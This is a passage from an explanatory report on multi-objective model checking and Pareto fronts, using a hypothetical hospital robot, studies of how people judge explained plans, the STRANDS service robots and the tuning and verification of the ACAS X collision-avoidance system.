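The model can also leave out relevant past events. Choudhary and colleagues warn that abrupt changes in vasopressor dose can cause high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat. A policy based only on the present state may change the dose suddenly and often, and the model does not record these jumps separately. Gross adds that the patients were treated between 2001 and 2012 and that clinical standards may have changed since.

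People may also change their behaviour in response to the agent. Suppose patients get used to a robot that passes every night, so that it wakes only 70 percent of sleepers. On a front computed from those nights, the 40 percent lottery leaves everyone asleep with probability 0.83. But if patients who hear the robot less often wake more easily, with probability 0.82, the actual figure is 0.806. An interval based on the nightly records could be narrow and still exclude the true value, because the records contain no nights under the new policy. Other reactions, such as a nurse blocking the door with a trolley, may not correspond to any transition in the model.

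Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe *stochastic games*, models in which several players pursue their own goals. These can represent a nurse who reacts to the robot, if the modeller knows what the nurse wants and can do. Otherwise the hospital has to try the new policy for a while and re-estimate the probabilities.

### Reading a front with error bands

On the ward, the hospital can compute the front for w = 0.9 and again for w = 0.7. Both fronts start at the corridor's point, (0.70, 0.95), and they end at (0.95, 0.55) and (0.95, 0.65) respectively. For any w in this range, the robot can achieve every combination on or below the lower front and none above the upper one. Whether it can achieve a combination between the two depends on the patients. The staff's earlier request, to be on time with probability 0.85 and wake nobody with probability 0.75, lies between them. The certificate that ruled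 it out was correct for w = 0.8, but a lottery meets the request if w is below about 0.77.

The band has no width at the corridor's end because the model treats the corridor's figures as known. Someone who looks only at the lower front will therefore lean towards the corridor, partly because it disturbs fewer patients and partly because the hospital knows more about it. Separating these reasons is useful because a few weeks of counting could remove the second. The assumption of known figures also needs checking, because the lottery's small advantage over waiting at w = 0.8 disappears if the corridor wakes somebody with probability 0.07 instead of 0.05.

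An interval doesn't imply that its middle is more likely than its ends, so a band shouldn't be read as a bell curve around the best estimate. For a particular decision, computing where the conclusion would change is often more useful. The managers told patients that sleep and punctuality count equally, but the ward route contradicts this at w = 0.8 and throughout the range. The contradiction would disappear only if the robot woke no more than 60 percent of the sleepers it passed. The night staff may be able to say whether that is plausible, even if they could not have supplied the figure of 0.8.

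## Showing trade-offs to the people affected

Few patients or nurses have read a Pareto front, so Sukkerd and colleagues describe a few of its points in sentences. For each value, their program looks for an alternative that does better on that value than the robot's plan, then describes what the alternative would improve and what it would make worse.

### From the front to a sentence

Suppose the robot takes the ward route, which is on time with probability 0.95 and wakes nobody with probability 0.60. The program takes one value at a time, here quiet, and sets a minimum improvement, say five percentage points. Among the deterministic plans that reach this minimum, it picks the one that does best on the remaining values. Sukkerd and colleagues leave out lotteries because a robot carries out each delivery only once and a lottery is harder to describe.

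With these settings the program picks waiting for a clear ward, and the explanation would read roughly like this:

> Waiting for a clear ward would raise the chance of waking nobody from 60 to 80 percent but lower the chance of an on-time delivery from 95 to 80 percent. The robot takes the ward route because the extra quiet is not worth the extra late deliveries.

No plan is more punctual than the ward route, so for punctuality the program just reports that the value is already the best possible.

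The first two sentences of the explanation are facts about the model. The third gives a reason, which is accurate only if the planner minimises a weighted sum, as the paper's planner does. A trained neural network may not choose actions that way. The original template is also in the first person ("I decided not to do that because"), which attributes to the robot a judgement that the hospital made when it set the weights. A patient who disagrees with that judgement should raise this with the hospital.

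The minimum improvement affects which alternatives the explanation shows. If the program requires 30 percentage points instead of five, waiting no longer qualifies, and the explanation compares the ward route with the service corridor, which gains 35 points of quiet and loses 25 of punctuality. Sukkerd and colleagues warn that a very small minimum can produce alternatives too similar to be informative, but they leave its size to the system's designer.

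### How well people judged the robot's plan

To test the explanations, Sukkerd and colleagues recruited 106 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They excluded seven who miscalculated the cost of a plan or failed an easy test question. Of the remaining 99 people, 50 saw alternatives and 49 did not. Each person judged three routes, which gave 297 answers to 48 different questions. Some routes were the best available for the participant's assigned dollar preferences. The program had computed the other, misaligned routes from different, randomly drawn preferences.

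The 3.8-fold increase in the odds of a correct answer is hard to picture, but the regression behind it also gives probabilities. For a typical participant and a typical question, the probability of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), with z = 0.75 + 1.34a − 1.01m

where a is 1 if the participant saw alternatives and m is 1 if the route was misaligned. Otherwise they are 0.

| Robot's route | Correct without alternatives | Correct with alternatives |
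|---|---|---|
| Best for the participant | 68% | 89% |
| Misaligned | 44% | 75% |

The statement in the paper's discussion that people were "3.8 times more likely to be correct" is a misreading of the odds ratio. The probability of being correct rose by a factor of 1.7 for misaligned routes and 1.3 for the others.

The improvement is still large, as the table shows. Without alternatives, a typical participant accepted 68 percent of the good routes and 56 percent of the bad ones, so their approval was very weak evidence that a route was good. With alternatives, they accepted 89 percent of the good routes and 25 percent of the bad ones.

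Without alternatives, participants were about as confident when the route was misaligned as when it wasn't, averaging about 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 4. Seeing alternatives raised confidence by 0.42. Sukkerd and colleagues also computed a score that adds a participant's confidence when the answer is right and subtracts it when the answer is wrong. For misaligned routes, the regression estimate of this score was −0.24 without alternatives and 1.48 with them. If a hospital shows its staff one plan with a few figures and asks whether they are happy with it, they may therefore confidently approve the wrong plan.

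The task was narrow, though. Preferences were given in dollars, so participants could add up each alternative's gains and losses, whereas a patient has no exchange rate between sleep and medicine. There were only three values, every map had the same layout, and nobody saw a plotted front. The participants were also practised at this sort of work, since each had completed over 50,000 tasks on the website and passed a qualification test. The experiment shows that people can use alternatives to check a plan against preferences they already have, but not whether alternatives help people work out what they prefer.

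### Feeling informed and being informed

Other studies mostly asked people whether they had understood, which is easier than testing them. Chen, Boggess and Feng (*Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, 2020) showed 100 people routes on three grid maps, each with seven different explanations. People rated their understanding higher when an explanation gave a reason for a move, such as that it led to the shortest route, and lower when it covered only the critical moves, where another choice would have made a real difference. Chen and colleagues predicted that giving reasons for only the critical moves would increase understanding. It did not, although people took less time with this explanation than with a list of every move. The paper's summary is more positive, stating that contrastive explanations increase understanding overall.

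It's unclear how serious the drop for critical moves is. A list of every move may feel complete without helping people judge the route. The study also counted higher trust as a success, but trust is only useful if the plan deserves it. Sukkerd's participants were just as confident about the bad routes.

A later experiment suggests that people's ratings can fail to reflect an improvement in their understanding. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 people read summaries of how a team of agents behaves and answered questions about it. They answered better with a new kind of summary than with an older kind, but rated the new one only slightly higher for completeness and no differently on the other scales. Staff who picked the display they liked best might have little reason to choose the one that taught them more.

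Preferences matter too, because people may not read explanations they dislike. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) reports a study in which 82 people favoured explanations that gave ample information and described the whole strategy rather than single actions. Model checking fits the latter preference well because its figures describe whole policies, but the study did not test whether people understood the explanations.

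*What Impact do my Preferences Have?* (Wohlrab, Vierhauser and Nilsson, 2024) describes the closest thing to a working display for the ward, a prototype called OBJUST. It has sliders for the importance of travel time, safety and privacy. It draws the resulting route on a map next to the best route for each value alone, lists the figures for all three values and adds a short text. Before they had the tool, no participant could satisfactorily explain why a route was best unless only one value counted. With it, their explanations improved from task to task.

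Wohlrab and colleagues call their evaluation a pilot study. It had only seven participants and no control group. Four participants had already struggled with similar tasks by hand in an earlier phase, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. All seven found that the drawn routes made the problem less complex, but only four said the same of the contrastive text, and two found the text unhelpful. This slim evidence suggests that a sentence like the one about waiting for a clear ward should come with a map.

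### Too many values for a plot

A front for two values is a line, and a front for three is a surface, which a screen can show from only one angle at a time. With more than three values, designers often draw a flat plot for each pair, which means 15 plots for six values and 45 for ten. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) used these plots for production recipes and found the result "still hard to visualize", even for experts.

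Two-dimensional plots can also mislead. A policy that spares a frightened patient can look like a mistake on a plot of punctuality against quiet, because its benefit to the patient is shown on a different plot.

The number of points also grows with the number of values, because a policy is harder to dominate when it can excel in more ways. Among 1,000 policies with random, independent scores on each value, an average of about seven are undominated with two values, 29 with three, and 270 with six. Real values are seldom independent, so the numbers will differ, but a longer list of values usually leaves people with more options to compare.

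A common remedy is the parallel-coordinates plot, which has one vertical axis for each value and one zigzag line for each policy. *ParetoLens* (2025) combines such a plot with projections and a data table, so that an analyst can filter and highlight options. Readers can easily follow one policy across all the values, but they can easily compare two values only if their axes are next to each other. With six axes, only five of the 15 pairs are.

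Another remedy is to show fewer axes. In *Explaining quality attribute tradeoffs in automated planning for self-adaptive systems*, Wohlrab, Cámara and colleagues use methods such as principal component analysis, which replaces many quantities with a few mixtures of them, and assess how much of the variation between plans remains. This may suit engineers, but a nurse would have to interpret an axis that mixes quiet and privacy. The method also keeps the largest numerical differences, so a risk of injury that ranges from 0.001 to 0.003 can disappear from the plot unless someone rescales the values first.

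Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues (2023), in *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?*, survey these techniques and note that they are scattered across many fields. For patients and nurses, a table with a few rows is probably better than any of them, though somebody has to decide which rows to include. Hayes and colleagues similarly say that choosing is fairly straightforward if the set of options is small enough to show in full.

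### The behaviour behind a point

Two policies can be close together on the front but behave very differently. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* shows this with a submarine that trades treasure against time. The designers placed treasures on the left and right of the map, so a small step along the front can reverse the submarine's direction. The two values don't show this change, which would matter a great deal if the right half were dangerous water. On the ward, policies at (0.80, 0.80) and (0.79, 0.81) would be almost the same dot, but one might always pass the bed by the door and the other the bed by the window.

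The paper proposes a way to find such pairs automatically. The method records 50 runs of each policy and trains a neural network to convert each run into a list of numbers, so that similar runs get similar lists. It then compares how differently two policies behave with how far apart they are on the front, and flags pairs where the two distances don't match. People must still judge whether a flagged difference matters. For example, a night nurse who knows that the patient by the door is a light sleeper could decide quickly.

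*TREX* (2026) also starts from recorded runs. It groups stretches of behaviour and measures how each group relates to the objectives. The paper tests this on simulated running and swimming robots.

It is also possible to show people a few complete runs. *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (2023) proves that a policy with k objectives can always be represented by at most k + 1 example runs with suitable weights, whose weighted average matches the policy's values exactly. For the ward route, three nights are enough:

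| Example night | Weight | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| On time, nobody woken | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| On time, somebody woken | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Late, nobody woken | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Late, somebody woken | not shown | 0.02 |

The first three weights give exactly 0.95 for punctuality and 0.60 for quiet, but the worst kind of night, when the medicine is late and a patient also wakes, no longer appears. According to the paper, its sets may miss rare events. Whoever prepares the ward's display should add such nights by hand, with their true probabilities, because they are often the ones people most want to know about.

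### Finding out what people want

Once people can see the options, somebody has to pick one. OBJUST's sliders use the Analytic Hierarchy Process, in which a person compares values in pairs and rates how much more important one is than the other. If a nurse rates punctuality three times as important as quiet, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the ward route scores highest. She may not have meant to accept that somebody wakes on 40 percent of nights. An abstract rating of importance is a poor guide to the amounts she would accept, so it helps that OBJUST shows the resulting route at once and lets her move the slider back.

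Another weakness of the sliders is that OBJUST divides a route's score for each value by the lowest score any route could achieve for that value. If the safest route has a collision score of 1 and safety has a weight of 0.5, each additional collision point adds 0.5 to a route's weighted score. If the safest route in another building scores 2, the same point adds only 0.25. A supervisor who keeps the same slider setting in both buildings therefore unknowingly makes each collision count half as much in the second.

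A program can avoid some of these problems by asking people which of two whole policies they prefer and working out their weights from the answers. Someone who picks the ward route over the corridor must value punctuality at least 1.4 times as much as quiet. Many sensible people would prefer waiting to both routes, but no set of weights makes waiting the best choice, so a program that assumes weights has to treat one of their answers as a mistake. It would be better to let them choose waiting directly.

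People also change their minds while they are choosing. *ParetoChat* (2026), which describes a language-model interface, cites experiments from the 1990s in which people went back to options they had discarded, made mistakes, and only gradually discovered preferences they hadn't held at the start. A questionnaire given on the day the robot arrives would miss preferences that they develop later. ParetoChat lets people state their wishes in conversation and keeps a history of the options they have seen, so they can return to one.

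It also assumes that the objectives cover everything relevant to the decision, and it has no systematic way to detect a hidden criterion. A nurse who says that quiet matters most but keeps rejecting the corridor probably has a reason the model leaves out, such as knowing that the porters park the emergency trolley there. When someone's choices keep contradicting their stated priorities, the modeller should ask why before adjusting the weights.

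### When people disagree

ParetoChat also lacks support for groups, which is a common gap. *Toward a Logic of Generalization about Visualization as a Decision Aid* (2025) observes that visualisation research tends to focus on one person making one decision alone. On a ward, the robot affects the managers who buy it, the nurses who work with it and the patients it keeps awake.

The simplest way to combine their preferences is to average the weights. Suppose the nurses give punctuality a weight of 2/3 and the patients give it 1/3. The average is 1/2, so the robot takes the corridor. A ward where everyone thought both values equally important would get the same result, so the average hides the disagreement. Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If the nurses claim a weight of 0.9, the average rises to 0.62 and the robot takes the ward route.

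Limits make negotiation more honest because a model checker can compute how far apart the two sides are. Suppose the nurses insist on 0.85 for punctuality and the patients on 0.75 for quiet. No policy can meet both limits, but one that meets the nurses' limit can reach 0.74 for quiet, and one that meets the patients' limit can reach 0.843 for punctuality. The two sides are about one percentage point apart, a difference that a short conversation could resolve.

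That holds only if both sides accept a lottery. Without one, the ward route misses the patients' limit by 15 points and waiting misses the nurses' limit by five. The real disagreement may then be about lotteries, and arguing about the relative importance of sleep would waste both sides' time.

People's reasons for their preferences help as much as the figures. If the nurses explain that they need punctuality for a few urgent doses, the modeller can split the objective in two and look for a policy that drives through the ward only for those doses. Neither side could have found that policy by bargaining over a single weight. If talks fail, someone still has to decide whose limit gives way, because the figures can't settle that. Patients who are asleep, confused or not yet admitted also need somebody to speak for them.

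### Preferences that change while the robot works

Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, argue that ethical preferences vary between people and change over time, so a system should keep collecting and renegotiating them while it runs. They borrow a distinction between hard ethics, the limits set by law and safety, and soft ethics, the choices that remain within those limits. In their example of a drone that monitors the environment, aviation rules are fixed, but the acceptable level of disturbance to wildlife may depend on the season. They conclude that designers should specify how a system will acquire and update preferences rather than try to settle them in advance. The paper is a research agenda, and its proposals have not been tested on a working system.

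Wohlrab, Meira-Góes and Vierhauser write in *Run-Time Adaptation of Quality Attributes for Automated Planning* that most approaches to automated planning were not designed to change priorities during operation. Many planners would therefore need rebuilding to allow this. Once the Pareto front has been computed, the hospital can switch to another point on it without a new search. It could let the night staff choose a policy each evening from those that wake nobody with probability at least 0.80, so that the limit would hold that night whichever one they chose.

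Switching in the middle of a run is riskier, because the combination is a new policy that nobody has checked. Suppose the robot waits at the east door under one policy and at the west door under another, and each policy is quiet enough on its own. If two nurses keep changing the setting, the robot may spend the night moving between the doors past every bed. The model has to include these switches for any limit to cover them. Even if the staff switch only in the evening, the model has to include the switches when a property spans many nights, such as how often one patient wakes in a month.

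Someone must also decide who may change the setting. A nurse under pressure at night has good reason to prefer punctuality, and the patients who would object are asleep. Autili and colleagues want negotiation to include people affected by a system they don't use, but it is hard to see how sleeping patients could take part. Agreeing in advance on the range of permitted policies seems more realistic.

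### Who decides what is on the screen

Whoever selects the rows of the table can steer the choice. Suppose a company sells the hospital a robot whose policy is on time with probability 0.75 and wakes nobody with probability 0.75. The company's brochure leaves out waiting, which is better on both values, and compares the policy only with the ward route, at (0.95, 0.60), and the corridor, at (0.70, 0.95). Every figure is correct, but the company's policy looks like a sensible compromise because neither alternative shown dominates it.

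Choosing which policies to show can distort how the trade-offs look, even if nobody intends it. *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization* (Boehmer and Wittmann, 2025) studies rules for choosing a few points to represent a whole front. *Uniformity* selects points that are as far apart as possible, while *coverage* selects points so that every omitted point is close to a chosen one. Both measure distance by adding the differences in each value, so the ward route and the corridor are 0.25 + 0.35 = 0.60 apart. If there is room for two of the robot's three deterministic policies, uniformity selects these two and leaves out waiting, but if there is room for only one, coverage selects waiting.

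Both rules can also drop a policy from the display because it has improved. Suppose the robot has a fourth policy, to drive slowly through the ward, at (0.85, 0.73), and the display has room for three. Uniformity shows the ward route, the corridor and waiting, because waiting is at least 0.25 from both of the others and the slow drive is only 0.23 from the ward route. If an engineer then fits a quieter fan, waiting improves from (0.80, 0.80) to (0.80, 0.84), which brings it within 0.21 of the corridor. Uniformity then shows the staff the slow drive instead of waiting.

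Boehmer and Wittmann propose *directed coverage*, which counts only the values on which an omitted point beats the displayed one. Under this rule, a policy can't lose its place by improving, but not every unusual point is guaranteed a place. The choice of rule matters because people can choose only policies they know about. In Boehmer and Wittmann's experiments, it had a "decisive impact" on what was selected, though they did not study whether people then choose differently.

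Part of this worry applies to any method, since a designer who trains the robot on a single hidden reward has even more control over the outcome. But the designer still chooses the objectives, and that power is harder to limit than the power to choose the rows.

The selection of rows, at least, is easy to check if people can query the model themselves. A nurse who reads the company's brochure could ask for the quietest policy that is on time with probability at least 0.75. The model checker would return a lottery that leaves everyone asleep with probability 0.88. If she rules out lotteries, it would return waiting, which leaves everyone asleep with probability 0.80. This one question is enough to expose the omission, provided the company has to hand over the model along with the brochure.

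## Use in working systems

The hospital robot is hypothetical, and the sepsis and bridge policies exist only in simulation. Case studies like these can show that a trade-off is computable, but showing that the result changed what a machine does requires a working system. Accounts of model checking in practice often mix such case studies with two stronger kinds of use. In a few projects, a model checker computed the policy that a robot then followed among people or at sea. In others, engineers produced a policy by different means, and researchers used model checking to find out how it would behave. A well-documented example of this second kind is ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid mid-air collisions.

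### Robots in offices and a care home

The European project STRANDS put mobile robots into everyday buildings for weeks or months at a time. *Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots* (Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues, 2019) describes how the robots planned their tasks.

1. A designer marks the important places on the robot's map and the routes between them.
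2. The robot's own records supply the probability of getting through each route at a given time of day and the expected travel time. Together with the map, these figures form an MDP.
3. The designer writes the task as a formula in temporal logic, such as visiting three rooms without first entering the space in front of a fire exit.
4. PRISM computes a policy, and the robot's software carries it out one action at a time.

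A closed door can make the whole task impossible, so the planner has three objectives in a fixed order of priority. It first maximises the probability of finishing the task. If several policies tie, it picks those that complete the most of the task on average, and among those, the one with the lowest expected time.

In a simulated building, the robot had to visit three rooms whose doors were each open with probability 0.9. The direct route would have left it in front of the fire exit with probability 0.2, so the robot took a detour. It completed the task with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, in an expected 17.3 seconds. If it found a door closed, it went on to the remaining rooms. With a simpler planner that maximised only the probability of complete success, the robot stopped at a closed door because it had no instructions for that situation.

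The largest real building was an innovation centre in Milton Keynes, England, covering more than 2,000 square metres. Its map had 94 marked places and four doors that the robot could pass only if somebody held them open. The robot carried objects from one member of staff to another, and returned them to the sender if the recipient didn't take them. The formula for this task also required the robot to drive away afterwards, because the designers thought it awkward for it to stay next to someone. The model had 10,976 states, or 16,672 once it also recorded progress on the task. Building the model, solving it and loading the policy took less than seven seconds, so the robot could plan each delivery when it was needed.

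The same planner ran at a security company's offices and at a care home for elderly people in Vienna, in deployments of up to four months. The Oxford Robotics Institute's *Mission Planning for Mobile Robots with Probabilistic Guarantees* reports that the group's deployments total more than a year of autonomous operation.

The STRANDS planner, which Kwiatkowska and colleagues accurately describe as using multi-objective model checking, ranks its objectives in a fixed order, so it yields a single policy and no Pareto front. It considers time only after maximising the probability of success. If one route succeeded with probability 0.951 in ten minutes and another with probability 0.950 in two minutes, the robot would take the ten-minute route. Many office workers would prefer the faster route, but they would never learn that it existed. Lacerda and colleagues note that the planner could easily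 be changed to accept a slightly lower probability of success to save time, but they expected this to make little difference in their tasks, where the objectives are closely related. The designer made these decisions, while the staff who used the delivery service heard a spoken request and pressed a button on the robot's screen.

*Multi-Objective Policy Generation for Mobile Robots under Probabilistic Time-Bounded Guarantees* (Lacerda, Parker and Hawes, 2017) uses a Pareto front to make computing a robot's policy faster. In its care-home scenario, a robot has to make a delivery and also tries to entertain patients, which takes time. The program first explores policies on the front between expected delivery time and entertainment. It then uses these policies to cut down a second model with more detailed timing, from which it computes a policy with a guaranteed probability of finishing within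 a time limit. Nobody at a care home has to look at the front for this to work. The abstract mentions no run on a physical robot, so it is safest to count this as a case study. STRANDS robots worked in the Vienna care home, but that doesn't establish that they traded deliveries against entertainment there.

Budd and colleagues (2022) used probabilistic model checking to plan missions for autonomous underwater vehicles that collect data from underwater sensor networks, and the planner had a real trial. According to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, the resulting policies outperformed the existing hand-designed ones. Their September 2025 survey doesn't give the margin, the size of the model or the competing aims. The trial is good evidence that the old policies left room for improvement, but not that the new ones are on the Pareto front. The survey's two examples of robots that plan this way in the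 real world are STRANDS and this trial.

### How ACAS X chooses its advice

Large airliners carry a device that tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to climb or descend when a collision seems less than a minute away. Aviation regulations currently require a device called TCAS, which follows a long list of if-then rules. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains how the developers of ACAS X, the system meant to succeed TCAS, replaced those rules with a table of numbers derived from an MDP.

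In an early published version, a state consists of the height difference between the two aircraft, their vertical speeds, the latest advice, whether the pilot is following it, and the number of seconds until the aircraft would meet if they were at the same height. The possible actions are to give no advice or to tell the pilot to climb or descend at a certain rate. Pilots need time to react, so in the model a pilot has a 1/6 chance each second of starting to follow a first piece of advice. The other aircraft's vertical speed changes at random.

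Each undesirable event has a cost. A near-collision, in which the aircraft come within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally, costs by far the most. Alerting the pilot costs less, and so do strengthening the advice and reversing it from "climb" to "descend" or the other way round. Ending an alert earns a small reward. The table then comes from working backwards in time:

Tₜ(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s, a, s′) · minₐ′ Tₜ₋₁(s′, a′)

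Here t is the number of seconds left, from 1 to 40, and c(s, a) is the immediate cost of giving advice a in state s. At t = 0, the cost is that of a near-collision if one has occurred and zero otherwise. In flight, the system looks up the current state and gives the advice with the lowest expected cost. Its sensors are imprecise, so it averages the entries for all the states the aircraft might be in. It also adds some costs during the flight, for example to avoid telling a pilot to descend close to the ground.

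This is the same backward calculation that a model checker performs for a property with a deadline, but the developers derived the table by dynamic programming, and model checking was used afterwards to analyse the results.

The penalties determine how ACAS X trades off needless alerts against the risk of a collision. If a near-collision carried 1,000 times the penalty of an alert and nothing else mattered, the system would alert the pilot only when doing so lowered the probability of a near-collision by more than 0.001. Some of the resulting behaviour is surprising. When both aircraft are flying level at the same height, ACAS X waits before advising the pilot, because the other aircraft will probably drift up or down and make the better direction clear. In the last seconds before some collisions it gives no advice, because neither climbing nor descending would help and an alert would only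 add to the penalty.

### Fewer collisions or fewer alerts

*Multi-Objective Optimization of Next-Generation Aircraft Collision Avoidance Software* (Lepird, 2015) points out that a system tuned only to prevent near-collisions would alert pilots too often to be useful. TCAS already had this problem. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that more than 80 percent of TCAS alerts occur during normal operations. Around busy US airports, about half of the alerts came from aircraft passing 500 feet above or below each other, a normal separation when pilots can see the other aircraft. Pilots who hear many needless alerts may stop trusting the system.

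Holland and colleagues spent fifteen months adjusting the costs. They produced nine versions of the table and tested each on millions of simulated encounters and more than 100,000 recorded ones. The early versions were safer than TCAS but would have been unpleasant to fly with.

| Compared with TCAS | Early versions | Ninth version |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of a near-collision | Substantially lower | 59% lower |
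| All alerts | Fewer | 50% or 59% fewer |
| Alerts that demand a climb or descent | More | 28% fewer |
| Reversals of advice | Nearly five times as many | 65% or 68% fewer |
| Advice to cross the other aircraft's height | 54% more | 53% fewer |
| Strengthened advice | Not reported | 6% more |

Where the table has two figures, both come from the paper. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports a 52 percent reduction in alerts in recorded encounters, from 252,656 to 121,267.

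In one simulated encounter, the first version reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds without resolving the conflict. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite. The infinite penalty turned part of an objective into a hard constraint.

The team also required ACAS X to be at least as good as TCAS on every measure, which is close to requiring a policy that dominates TCAS. The ninth version narrowly missed this standard because it strengthened its advice more often. Holland and colleagues explain that ACAS X starts with the mildest advice that seems safe and strengthens it only if the aircraft continue to converge, whereas TCAS often starts with a disruptive alert and weakens it later. Some pilots may consider that an improvement. Many different policies could meet the requirement, and the costs still determine which one pilots get.

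Lepird tried to base the costs on people's preferences. Aviation experts from around the world chose between pairs of designs, and a program inferred from their answers how much each measure mattered to them. Lepird also used a genetic algorithm to approximate a Pareto front for traffic alerts, which are milder warnings that point out a nearby aircraft without telling the pilot what to do. The front revealed a weakness in the alert logic, and a revised version performed better on every measure. The front therefore led to a better design, although it came from repeated simulation and not from a model checker.

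### What model checking found

In *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014), working at NASA's Ames Research Center, rebuilt and checked the early published version of the system. Their model had 4,815,720 states. PRISM could load a simplified version but not analyse it, and they gave up after ten minutes. They wrote their own program instead. Each second's values depend only on those for the second before, so the program kept only one second's values in memory at a time, which reduced memory use to 2.5 percent.

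The probability of a near-collision was at most 0.000692 from any starting state. If the pilot always followed advice immediately, the maximum fell to 0.000000023, about 30,000 times lower. Nearly all of the remaining risk in the model therefore came from pilots who reacted late or not at all, and no change to the costs can fully remove that risk.

They also examined cases in which the system gives no advice before a collision. A pilot who hears nothing may conclude that there is no danger, and the costs include no penalty for misleading the pilot. They wrote a formula for the probability of reaching a state in which the system gives no advice although the probability of a near-collision is more than 0.1. This probability was at most 0.3 percent from any starting state, so the problem exists but is rare.

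Von Essen and Giannakopoulou used another formula to find alerts that stop and then start again. In one case, the system told the pilot to climb, withdrew the advice, and a second later told the pilot to descend. The researchers suspected that the costs encouraged this. Reversing the advice directly incurred the cost of a reversal, but ending the alert and starting a new one in the opposite direction incurred only the smaller cost of an alert and earned the reward for ending one. If they were right, the system was reversing its advice without incurring the cost meant to discourage reversals. The formula could expose this because it described the sequence that pilots would experience, which the individual costs did not.

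### Part of a Pareto front for ACAS X

The designers had chosen the original costs by intuition. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou wanted a more systematic method, so they approximated part of the Pareto front between near-collisions and alerts. The user sets a target for each measure, and the program searches for points on the front that meet all the targets. In one run, the first eight points missed the target and the next eleven met it.

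The program also searched for policies that were better than the original on every measure, including how often advice was strengthened or reversed. The results depended on how finely the model divided heights and vertical speeds. The table compares the original policy with a new one on a medium grid and a fine grid. The simulated encounters were deliberately dangerous, so the figures are far higher than they would be in ordinary flying.

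| Policy | Grid used for checking | Near-collisions per million encounters | Alerts per million encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Medium | 485 | 631,000 |
| New | Medium | 419 | 630,600 |
| Original | Fine | 290 | 624,500 |
| New | Fine | 231 | 630,800 |

On the medium grid, the new policy dominates the original, so the original looks wasteful. On the fine grid, the new policy still has 20 percent fewer near-collisions but gives 6,300 more alerts per million encounters, or about 108 additional alerts for each near-collision avoided. Most passengers would probably accept the extra alerts, and many pilots might too, but this is a trade-off. Whether the two policies appear to present a conflict of values can thus depend on the grid's resolution, a technical setting that few stakeholders would think to ask about.

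The effect of the costs also depended on the grid. When von Essen and Giannakopoulou made the grid finer without changing the costs, the optimal policy produced significantly fewer alerts but significantly more near-collisions. It scored better overall because the lower cost of alerts outweighed the higher cost of near-collisions. Refining the model without adjusting the costs can therefore make the system less safe, though an engineer might expect the opposite. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou recommend setting target rates for near-collisions and alerts first, then computing the costs from those.

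Simulations that did not use a grid confirmed part of the result. In nearly 39 million runs, the original policy had an estimated 248 to 258 near-collisions per million encounters, compared with 206 to 216 for the new one. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou advised the ACAS X team to make the height steps finer first if the table could not grow in every dimension. They also proposed showing the trade-offs to aviation experts, who could pick a policy or ask for a closer look at part of the front. Their study used an older version of the system, and they presented these ideas as recommendations, not as changes the team had made.

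In *Probabilistic model checking of the next-generation airborne collision avoidance system*, Genin, Schmidt and colleagues (2016) analysed ACAS X as a Markov chain. They computed the probability of near-collisions and of undesirable sequences of advice from every state, and the most likely way for each to happen. More detailed simulations of the full system confirmed many of their observations. Like the chain for the sepsis policy, theirs covers only one policy.

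### Approval and the people consulted

*Adaptive Stress Testing* reports that RTCA, the American organisation that writes standards for aircraft electronics, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS on 20 September 2018. Katz and colleagues report that by October 2025 international bodies had accepted it as a standard and the US aviation authority had issued instructions for manufacturers. Large aircraft still had to carry TCAS, and Katz and colleagues expect it to remain in use long after ACAS X arrives. Further versions of ACAS X are meant for drones and helicopters. The need for a helicopter version became clearer in January 2025, when an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington even though TCAS had worked as intended.

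Some of the people affected by ACAS X had a say in it. The committees that agree on the standard include pilots' and air traffic controllers' unions as well as regulators, manufacturers and airlines. The design team regularly reported to these committees on safety and alerts. Pilots also commented on the alerts during test flights, and a nine-month evaluation across the United States led to changes in the traffic alerts. They were consulted much more than the office workers in the STRANDS project are known to have been about their robot's priorities. Passengers, who bear most of the risk of a collision, depended on regulators to represent them.

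There seems to be no documented case in which the people affected by an agent, rather than engineers or technical experts, chose from a Pareto front that a model checker had computed. The STRANDS planner didn't compute a Pareto front, the care-home program used one internally, and von Essen and Giannakopoulou only proposed showing theirs to experts. Lepird's experts came closest, but they compared designs in pairs, and their answers set the weights for an optimisation based on simulation.

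Pilots made their main contribution before anyone had computed a trade-off. During the development of TCAS, they told the designers that reversals and advice to cross another aircraft's altitude needed special care, because a pilot may hesitate to follow them. Both became separate measures for ACAS X. Without these measures, the first version would have looked like a clear success, because it had a lower collision risk and fewer alerts.
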